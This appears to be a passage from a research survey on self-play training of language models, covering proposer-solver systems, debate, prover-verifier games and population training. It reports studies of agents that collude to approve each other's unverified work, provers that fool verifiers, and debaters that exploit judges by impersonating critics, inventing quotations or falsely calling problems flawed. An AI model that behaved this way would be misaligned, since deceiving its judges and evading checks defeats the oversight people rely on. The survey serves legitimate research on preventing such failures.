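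A proposer and solver could still use a private convention to defeat a check like this one. If the convention helped the solver only when the proposer's documents were present, bad questions would pass and remain hard in open search. Nobody appears to have documented such a convention, or a proposer that smuggled answers to its solver, in any proposer-solver system. Kuba and colleagues considered the possibility, since their prompt forbids the proposer to include hints, but the prompt isn't evidence that it had happened. Wei and colleagues' warning about a private code is a prediction. Zhao and colleagues quote a worrying passage in which a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote of outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", but it mentions no arrangement between the proposer and solver.

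### Agents that approve each other's work

The best evidence comes from a game of mutual checking devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) had one model play both agents for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents do a task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug. They then exchange short messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. In the main version of the game, the log never fits in the messages, so every acceptance breaks the rules.

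After each episode, both agents receive the same reward, which is 10 points for each of the two verdicts that matched the true quality of the work. The model does about 87 percent of its tasks correctly, so an agent without a log can expect about 8.7 points from its own verdict if it accepts and 1.3 if it rejects. The agents remember their rewards from earlier episodes and the feedback on which verdicts were wrong.

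Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log, whatever their reasons. They tested a 27-billion-parameter model on ten sequences of tasks before and after training it to follow the rules.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Sequences with at least one collusive episode | 100% | 10% |
| Single verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
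| Agents' own tasks done correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The original model followed the rules in the first episode of every sequence and began to break them as feedback accumulated in its memory. Its weights stayed the same throughout, so training did not cause this collusion.

The remedy was to train on a different reward from the one the agents saw in the game. If the log had arrived, a correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1. If it had not, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned −1, even if the work was good. A fixed string comparison, not a model, determined whether the log had arrived.

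Luo and colleagues show why a penalty for accepting bad work would be a less reliable fix. Suppose an agent without the log earns 1 for a verdict that turns out right and −1 for one that turns out wrong, with an extra penalty λ for accepting bad work. Accepting still pays more on average whenever the share of correct work, p, exceeds

(2 + λ) ÷ (4 + λ)

The penalty has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks. It would have to be above 11 at p = 0.87 and above 36 at p = 0.95.

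The training also gave each piece of text its own reward. A verdict earned the reward described above, a message earned the average reward of both agents' verdicts, and work on a task earned +1 or −1 depending on whether the agent's own answer was correct. In a six-episode comparison after four of the twelve updates, leaving out the task reward raised collusion from 8.3 to 25.0 percent and lowered task success from 86.7 to 80.8 percent. Apparently, training the shared weights on one role had made the model worse at the other.

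In a version of the game where logs could be sent, the trained model accepted 92.3 percent of the time after receiving a complete log, almost the same as before training, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. When the researchers reworded the rules, the original model colluded in 51.7 percent of episodes and the trained model in none.

### Did those agents agree to collude?

The agents' behaviour depended little on their partners. When Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one, the untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent when paired with another untrained agent. It did so even though its trained partner rarely did the same in return. This suggests a shared optimum, in which each agent learns from the feedback that accepting is rewarded.

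Cahyono (2026) investigated this further in *Sticky Collusion*, with three other models playing a version of the same game. For each model, Cahyono saved 15 histories just after both agents had accepted without the log for the second time, then resumed each history under different conditions.

| Condition and measure | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues: episodes in which both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
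| Agents told the reward has stopped: episodes in which both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped: episodes in which both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stopped and one agent replaced: remaining agent's verdicts that accept | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stopped and one agent replaced: newcomer's verdicts that accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward started the behaviour, but memory kept it going. When one agent was replaced, the other usually kept colluding with its new partner. Cahyono notes that simple pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together stop doing so when they face a new rival, because each has adapted to one partner. Cahyono concludes that the language models had instead learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, whoever sent it. They had not learned to approve everything,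 because when the researcher let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

In 9 of the 45 histories, the agents explicitly agreed to relax the rule in the episode where they first both accepted. These pairs colluded in every episode after being told that the reward had stopped, but so did nearly all the other pairs of the same two models. Stopping the reward therefore could not distinguish an agreement from a habit that each agent had learned separately. All the histories came from pairs that had already colluded, so these figures may overstate how persistent collusion is in general.

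### How far this applies to proposers and solvers

Luo and colleagues' game resembles proposer-solver training in that one model fills both roles and one role's judgement affects the other's reward. But the two agents in the game have identical jobs, a shared reward, and a memory of earlier episodes. A proposer and solver usually interact over a single problem and keep no memory of it, except through changes to the weights. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward also falls as the solver succeeds more, and running Python code determines which answers are correct. Systems where the solver judges whether a problem is valid are closer to the game, especially if the solver also gets some reward when the problem passes.

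Researchers have so far shown that language-model agents can make explicit agreements to approve each other's unverified work, but not that a proposer and solver do anything similar during training. They could still learn a private convention, particularly for problems that would otherwise go unsolved. Researchers could look for one by training several pairs from the same starting model and having every solver attempt every proposer's problems. Each solver would probably do best on its partner's problems anyway, because it had practised similar ones. But if much of that advantage disappeared when another model reworded the problems, a private convention would become a serious possibility.

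## Does training by debate fail in the same ways?

The agents in Luo and colleagues' game both earned more when they skipped a check. Debate removes that shared interest by giving the two sides opposite rewards. But a judge decides who wins, so training can still fail if a debater learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, or if a debater who is right cannot show it.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

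Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which the two agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They hope that, if this is true, both agents will be honest at equilibrium.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't need to hear every argument about both places, because each agent picks the weakest point in the other's case.

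The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two. After about 30 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only reads one written answer is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions have short, checkable proofs. But perfect play assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.

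Irving and colleagues also foresaw that training might cycle. Both agents could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. If one started lying again, it could win for a while. They considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and a shared reward could lead the agents to collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

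### The prover-verifier game

A related game has only one untrusted speaker and trains the judge as well. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a prover to make the judge, a weaker network called the verifier, answer "yes" whether or not that was correct. They rewarded the verifier for being right. One task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there and answer "yes" only if it found a plus sign.

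The game is meant to produce a verifier that is complete, meaning some prover can always convince it when the true answer is "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince it when the true answer is "no". Anil and colleagues found that an equilibrium guarantees both properties only if the players choose their strategies in the right order.

| Order of play | What can happen at equilibrium |
|---|---|
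| The verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy | It gives the right answer to that problem without learning to check proofs |
| The prover chooses first | It sends messages that reveal nothing, since the verifier would use any information against it |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the problem | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| The verifier chooses first, before seeing the problem | The verifier is complete and sound |

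In the last case, a verifier that a prover could fool would do better by switching to a sound method of checking, because the prover would then respond with genuine proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this guarantee depends on restricting the strategies the two networks may use. Without those restrictions, the networks may reach an equilibrium in which the verifier is unreliable, and a reliable verifier may not be part of an equilibrium.

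Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the game with language models on grade-school mathematics. They prompted one prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when helpful and wrong ones when sneaky. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, using the known answers, and then trained the prover against it.

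The sneaky prover generally needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. Training worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover that resembles its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues also measured how easily people could check the solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each. Training only for correct answers produced the most accurate prover, but people became worse at judging its solutions. The helpful prover's solutions remained as easy to judge as at the start, but it was less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss by leaving the problem-solving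 model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form.

In another version, the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. In many rounds it eventually gave mostly wrong answers, although retrained verifiers usually took longer to fool. The method's main limitation is that retraining the verifier requires correct answers, and debate is intended for questions whose answers nobody knows.

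### A frozen judge, with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran the main test of whether an opponent can protect a fixed judge. In their debates, Alice solves mathematics problems and Bob criticises her solutions. In the baseline, Alice has no opponent and the judge sees only her solution. Alice and Bob are the same model, roughly comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the held-out problems on its own. The players' model started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

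To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and random verdicts score about 0.

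Suppose that 75 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.73. Alice then learns to write more persuasively without improving at mathematics, and the judge accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. Her reward increases because the acceptance rate rises from 75 to 94 percent, but the MCC falls to 0.34.

The baseline's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. Alice had learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. This commentary appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. She also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

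With a critic, the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer than in the baseline. Accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed near that level. The stability matters more in practice than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop the baseline at the right moment. Alice still relied on shortcuts in the debate runs, but she did not develop the baseline's other tricks to the same extent.

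The comparison is somewhat uneven because Alice changed more slowly in the debate runs. Two-player training needed a lower learning rate, a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. This would delay exploitation even if the critic did nothing. But slower training alone is unlikely to explain the higher peak, and runs with a critic that did not learn did no better than the baseline. Training the baseline for longer at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic. The study also pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with different prompts or word limits. It estimates a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

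They also tried two ways to help the judge without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose one sped up exploitation. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered the peak and steepened the decline.

### Testing whether the debaters were still improving

As with the steady win rates in *SPIRAL*, a steady win rate for Alice against the current Bob could mean that both are improving or that both are cycling. To distinguish these cases, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, matching each role against versions of the other from different points in training. The table shows invented win rates for Alice in a case of steady progress.

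| | Early Alice | Middle Alice | Late Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bob | 75% | 82% | 88% |
| Middle Bob | 66% | 75% | 82% |
| Late Bob | 58% | 66% | 75% |

At every stage of training, Alice wins 75 percent of debates against the Bob from that stage. But each later version of either player does better against any given version of the other. If the players were cycling, a later Alice might do worse than an earlier one against the same Bob.

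In the real experiment, Alice improved in this sense until about 40 percent of the way through training, when accuracy also levelled off. Bob improved for roughly the first 25 percent. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

This is a better test than the win rate alone, but Kenton and colleagues compared each version only with opponents from 5 percent of training earlier or later, so they could have missed a slow cycle. Matches between versions further apart in training would help, but they still would not measure exploitability.

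### When both sides learn what persuades

Alice still has an incentive to mislead the judge when she faces an opponent, and Bob has the same incentive. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment, on easier problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly won with false criticisms.

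Bob's instructions had little effect on this. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode it. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, the reward overrode that too, and training brought her back to a similar peak accuracy.

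To test debate with a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice reply to the critique raised accuracy further, almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. But the arguments got worse. Bob, the critic, invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. Accuracy can still improve as long as a correct solution receives a higher average reward than a wrong one, but the debates no longer show the judge why an answer is right.

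Bob seems to struggle more with persuading the judge of the truth than with finding it. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately on fixed solutions, this time using the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the reward depended on his own verdict, but improved only slowly when it depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from.

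### Earlier debaters trained by self-play

An earlier experiment also found that training debaters can help a judge, but not mainly through refutation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model with eight billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages they quoted. The debaters learned from comparisons between pairs of their own speeches, with the judge's confidence as the reward.

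This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. To find out why, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model argues for an assigned answer without seeing any opposing argument.

| What the judge considers | Judge's accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant's argument | 68% |
| Arguments for both answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
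| Arguments for both answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the case for both answers. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. This weakly supports Irving and colleagues' central claim, which is about refutation.

Training with an opponent seemed to discourage empty persuasion. Debaters quoted 96 percent more of the story than before training, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. When Arnesen and colleagues brought in a different judge, GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates correlated closely with those under the first judge (0.98). For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned some tricks that worked only on the judge they trained with.

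Other evidence on replies is mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge* found that replies did not help in debates on code, logic and mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues found that they did help when training used a weakened judge. Replies may matter more once a critic has learned to bluff.

### Human judges and AI judges

Almost all debate training uses AI judges because human time is expensive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether human and AI judges respond similarly to debate. People first chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers selected topics so that about half of the participants would start with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic passenger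 aircraft never existed.

| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, although 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Results for models were mixed, with no comparable gain in most conditions, and group voting did not significantly help them either. But the models in the table already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. Carro and colleagues also gave models simulated prior beliefs, which makes the comparison with people closer, and still found no consistent gain.

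These debaters were not trained against their judges, so the study does not measure how well the judges resist exploitation. A critic could make an AI judge harder to exploit over thousands of training steps even if reading a single debate barely improves the judge's accuracy. It is also unclear whether people would keep their advantage against debaters trained to persuade them.

### Flawed arguments that nobody can refute

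Even an unbiased judge can reach the wrong verdict if the honest side can't find the flaw. Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither player can check any single step. Bob may have solved the problem another way and so know that her answer is wrong. But if he has to challenge one step, he will pick the false one only 1 percent of the time, and the judge can't distinguish Alice's argument from a sound one.

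The problem of obfuscated arguments arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing it. It undermines the prime-counting method, which requires Bob to always know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues' theory avoids the problem only by giving the honest side unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that such an argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

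Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed Bob's role so that he doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither player can find the flaw, Alice can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can give such probabilities with computation comparable to Alice's.

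The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by slightly doubting many claims at once. The 100-step argument fails if any step is false. If Bob gives each step a probability of 0.99, his doubts are consistent with exactly one step being false. Suppose instead that Alice's conclusion needs only 60 of 100 claims to be true. With the same probabilities, one claim is false on average, and the chance that more than 40 are false is at most 1 in 41, however the errors are related.

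Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments of the second kind stable, because small changes in the probabilities of the individual claims hardly affect the conclusion. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can find a stable argument. Bob can defeat false arguments on average even if they are unstable, so when the method errs, it tends to reject true claims. The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each claim on its own.

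The proof also assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed before Bob chooses his, but in training both strategies usually change together. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the method with language models and reinforcement learning, using long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

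### What debate avoids by taking questions from outside

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, neither Alice nor Bob writes the problems, so they can't earn reward with guessing games, long chains of "or", or one type of exercise in many disguises. The experiment also needs no data gate to remove invalid problems. The judge's weights are fixed, so debate avoids the feedback loop of majority voting, in which training on a wrong answer makes the next vote more likely to be wrong. Alice can still exploit the judge's existing mistakes, but training can't add new ones.

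But using outside questions brings back the limits of a fixed set. Once the judge always accepts Alice's answers to a problem, she learns nothing more from it. A smaller set also sped up exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues trained the baseline on only a fifth of the problems, its reward on those problems rose faster, and its accuracy on new ones was lower. They suggest that a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific, so a trick that Alice learns on a few problems can work on all the others.

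A system that combined debate with a proposer would face both sets of failures, and they could make each other worse. Alice and Bob both learned to complain that problems were flawed or ambiguous. When the problems are carefully chosen, a judge can learn little from these complaints and could ignore them. But well over half of R-Zero's problems were invalid by its fifth round, so a judge of debates about problems like these would have to work out which complaints were true.

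## What does training a population of models fix?

Most of the systems described so far train each player against a single partner, usually another role of the same model. A population method gives each model several partners, which can be other models trained alongside it or stored earlier versions. Game researchers developed such methods mainly to stop cycling. In 2026, several groups applied them to language models that write problems for one another or vote on one another's answers.

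### Answering every past opponent

A rock-paper-scissors learner that always plays the best response to its latest move cycles through the three moves forever. In fictitious play, the learner instead plays the best response to the average of all its past moves. If it starts with rock, it plays paper next, and its record is then half rock and half paper. Against that mix, paper scores 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so it plays paper again. Scissors becomes the best response only after three rounds of paper, if the learner keeps its current move when two moves tie.

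| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 325 | 351 | 324 | 0.026 |

The average approaches one third for each move, but the latest move never gets better. From round 977 to round 1,054, the learner plays only scissors, which has an exploitability of 1. A developer who relies on fictitious play therefore has to deploy the average, for instance by picking a stored version at random for each game.

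### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to games with too many strategies to list. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing set of trained networks for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Play the networks against one another and record the average scores in a table.
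2. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of its networks.
3. Freeze those networks and train a new one by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the mixture.
4. Add the new network to the set.

Several older methods differ only in the second step. Putting all the weight on the newest network gives the learner that cycles, equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from the equilibrium of the table give double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock, adds paper and then scissors, and ends up playing each exactly one third of the time. It had to find every strategy in the game first, which would be infeasible in Go, but Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many larger games need only a small part of the full set.

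They also measured how much players depend on the partner they trained with. They trained pairs of players in a laser-tag game several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points on average and swapped pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34 percent. On the largest map the loss was 72 percent. With a parallel version of the algorithm that trained ten levels of players, the losses fell to 5.5 and 15 percent. Using only the top level instead of the mixture raised the loss on the smallest map from 5.5 to 14.7 percent. In two other games, which needed little coordination, swapping partners barely lowered scores even without this algorithm.

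Training a population did not guarantee low exploitability. In a small version of poker, population-trained players approached equilibrium faster than those from a competing method based on fictitious play, but ended up more exploitable. They did win more against fixed, weaker opponents.

### AlphaStar's league

According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious play was not enough to produce strong players of StarCraft II. The developers compare their solution to practising with friends who try to expose a player's flaws instead of trying to beat everybody. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three kinds of player:

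- Main agents train against themselves and against all past players, meeting the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- Main exploiters train only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The developers regularly reset the exploiters to a network that imitates human games, which kept them varied. Twelve learners trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 stored players. On the public game server, the final main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

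Smaller experiments on one map showed what each part contributed. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, but its worst win rate against any past version averaged 46 percent. Training only against past versions raised that worst win rate to about 70 percent but produced weaker players, rated 1,143 or 1,273 depending on how the program chose opponents. Mixing the two methods gave a rating of 1,540 and kept the worst win rate at about 70 percent. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

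Vinyals and colleagues also checked whether the league was cycling. They calculated the equilibrium mixture over all the players saved up to each point in training and found that most of the weight was on recent players. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, old players would have kept their share, because each would still beat some newer player. Over time, the main exploiters also became less successful, and the main agents did better against opponents the league had never faced.

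These checks are limited because the agents played anonymously online, so human opponents could not study them and prepare the kind of attack that researchers used to beat KataGo. The league also depended on human games for its initial strategies. DeepMind thought that without them the league had almost no chance of discovering good strategies, however varied its members.

### Four proposers and four solvers

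PopuLoRA applies the league idea to Absolute Zero's Python tasks, with the same rewards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained four proposers and four solvers. Eight full copies of a model with seven billion weights would have taken too much memory, so all eight share one frozen model and each trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. An adapter takes up tens of megabytes, while the model takes up tens of gigabytes.

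Each member of the population has a skill rating and an estimate of that rating's uncertainty. At every step, the training program pairs each proposer with a solver, favouring pairs with similar ratings. The proposer writes 72 problems, the solver attempts each valid one eight times, and Python checks the answers. The proposer's reward depends on its paired solver's solve rate. The ratings then change according to which side did better than expected.

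Every ten steps, the program replaces the lowest-ranked quarter of the members in each role. It ranks members by their rating minus a margin for uncertainty. Each replacement is a child of high-ranked members. Some children are copies of one parent with noise added or some components deleted. Others combine two parents, for example by taking each layer's weights from one or the other. In separate tests, children took 10 to 20 steps of training to regain their parents' performance, so a child could face the next round of replacement before it had recovered.

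The baseline was a single adapter that played both roles. Its solve rate climbed to nearly 100 percent while its programs became shorter and, on average, less complex. By step 100 it had produced a function whose entire body was "return number * 3". Creus Castanyer and colleagues chose that example as the most trivial valid problem of the step, so a typical problem was less extreme.

They attribute this to the baseline estimating the difficulty of its own problems. Python checks the answers in both systems, though, and the difference is that the baseline uses a single adapter that receives the updates for both roles. The baseline's entropy also fell almost to zero, so its eight attempts at a problem probably agreed most of the time. When all eight succeed, the proposer gets no reward for a valid problem, so only the penalty for invalid problems still affects its training, and that penalty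 pushes it towards simple programs.

In the population, solve rates rose and fell throughout training and programs became more complex. Answers grew to about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 250 for the baseline. The problems also covered a wider range of program structures, although four proposers would cover a wider range than one anyway, because they write four times as many problems.

The population's members averaged 27.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, compared with 17.3 percent for the baseline. They averaged 69.8 percent on the 500-problem mathematics test MATH-500, compared with the baseline's 59.4, and 38.2 percent over seven mathematics tests, compared with 34.1. On two easier coding tests, they led by less than two points.

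### How much comes from the population?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained a single pair, with one adapter as proposer and another as solver, and it avoided the collapse too. The table gives the solvers' scores. Total adapter updates equal the number of adapters times the number of training steps.

| Version | Total adapter updates | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
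| Untrained model | 0 | 14.3 | 55.0 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 200 | 16.5 | 65.5 | 42.3 |
| One proposer, one solver | 400 | 17.3 | 73.8 | 45.4 |
| Four proposers, four solvers | 1,600 | 27.4 | 70.0 | 45.5 |
| Eight of each, for half as many steps | 1,600 | 20.9 | 66.6 | 42.5 |

On average, one pair did as well as four pairs with a quarter of the updates. Separating the roles therefore explains essentially all of the average gain over the baseline. The four pairs did much better on LiveCodeBench but worse on several mathematics tests.

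The comparison with the baseline gave each adapter the same amount of training, so the population received eight times as much in total. Training the population took only 80 hours, against 61 for the baseline, because the adapters share the work of running the frozen model. A fairer test would compare the population with four pairs trained separately, with no rematching or replacement.

The baseline may also have been stronger than the main comparison suggests. Its mathematics scores are higher in this table than in the main comparison, and on eight tests the two sets of scores differ by almost exactly one standard deviation. This pattern would occur if there were two training runs and the main comparison used the one that was weaker in mathematics. The other run would then have averaged about 44.5 over the ten tests, within about a point of the population's average. Chance variation between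 runs would not explain the LiveCodeBench result, because both baseline runs would have scored below 18.

It is less clear that harder problems produced the gains. The four proposers never practised solving problems, yet they averaged 44.9 on the same tests, almost as high as the solvers. Writing valid programs is useful practice in itself, but an arms race that forced solvers to improve doesn't easily explain the proposers' scores. On LiveCodeBench, all eight adapters, proposers and solvers alike, scored between 26.9 and 27.5. These similar results may have a shared cause, such as a change in how the adapters write out answers.

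### Are the solve rates a sign of progress?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the oscillating solve rates to an arms race in which proposers find harder problems, solvers catch up, and proposers move on. But solve rates would also oscillate if proposers kept returning to types of problem that solvers had forgotten. The skill ratings don't show which explanation is right, because they compare members only with their contemporaries. PopuLoRA also draws its pairs only from current members, whereas AlphaStar protects its main agents from forgetting by training them against stored past opponents.

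Cross-play, the test that Kenton and colleagues used on debaters, would show whether solvers forget what they learned earlier, provided that each saved solver attempted problems from each saved proposer. If solvers from step 200 did worse than solvers from step 100 on problems written at step 100, they would have forgotten something, and a proposer could benefit by returning to those problems. The published cross-evaluations cover five points in training but compare only population members from the same point.

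Solvers could improve steadily on this measure while learning something useless, as in the theorem-proving run whose proposer drifted into writing statements with long chains of "or". Testing every saved solver on a fixed set of outside problems would guard against that.

### Taking the reward from another model's votes

In a population, one model can also supply the labels for another. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models side by side on human-written mathematics problems without using the answers. Each model answers every problem 12 times. An answer earns 1 if it matches the other model's most frequent answer and 0 otherwise, so a model's own answers don't help set the label it is scored against.

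Their analysis looks at one problem and treats all wrong answers as the same answer. Let p_A and p_B be the two models' chances of answering correctly. A model trained on its own votes ends up always right if its chance starts above one half, and always wrong if it starts below. When the models train on each other's votes, A's chance changes at the rate

q(p_A) × (2V(p_B) − 1)

where V(p_B) is the chance that B's majority answer is correct and q is always positive. A therefore improves whenever B's majority is more likely right than wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if p_A + p_B is above 1, and both end up wrong if it is below 1.

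| Starting chances (A, B) | Each trained on its own votes | Trained on each other's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

Yang and colleagues emphasise cases like the one in the top row, but the middle row is equally possible. Exchanging votes equally enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right and the set from which both end up wrong. The method raises average accuracy only if the correct model tends to be more confident when the two disagree. Real models also benefit from giving different wrong answers. If B's majority answer is wrong and A never gives it, all of A's attempts receive a reward of 0 and A's weights do not change.

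The benefit therefore depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Yang and colleagues measured this overlap before any training, using one answer from each model to each of 500 problems.

| Qwen2.5-7B paired with | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Both wrong with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, sampled again | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, from the same family | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% |
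| Llama-3.1-8B, from another family | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |

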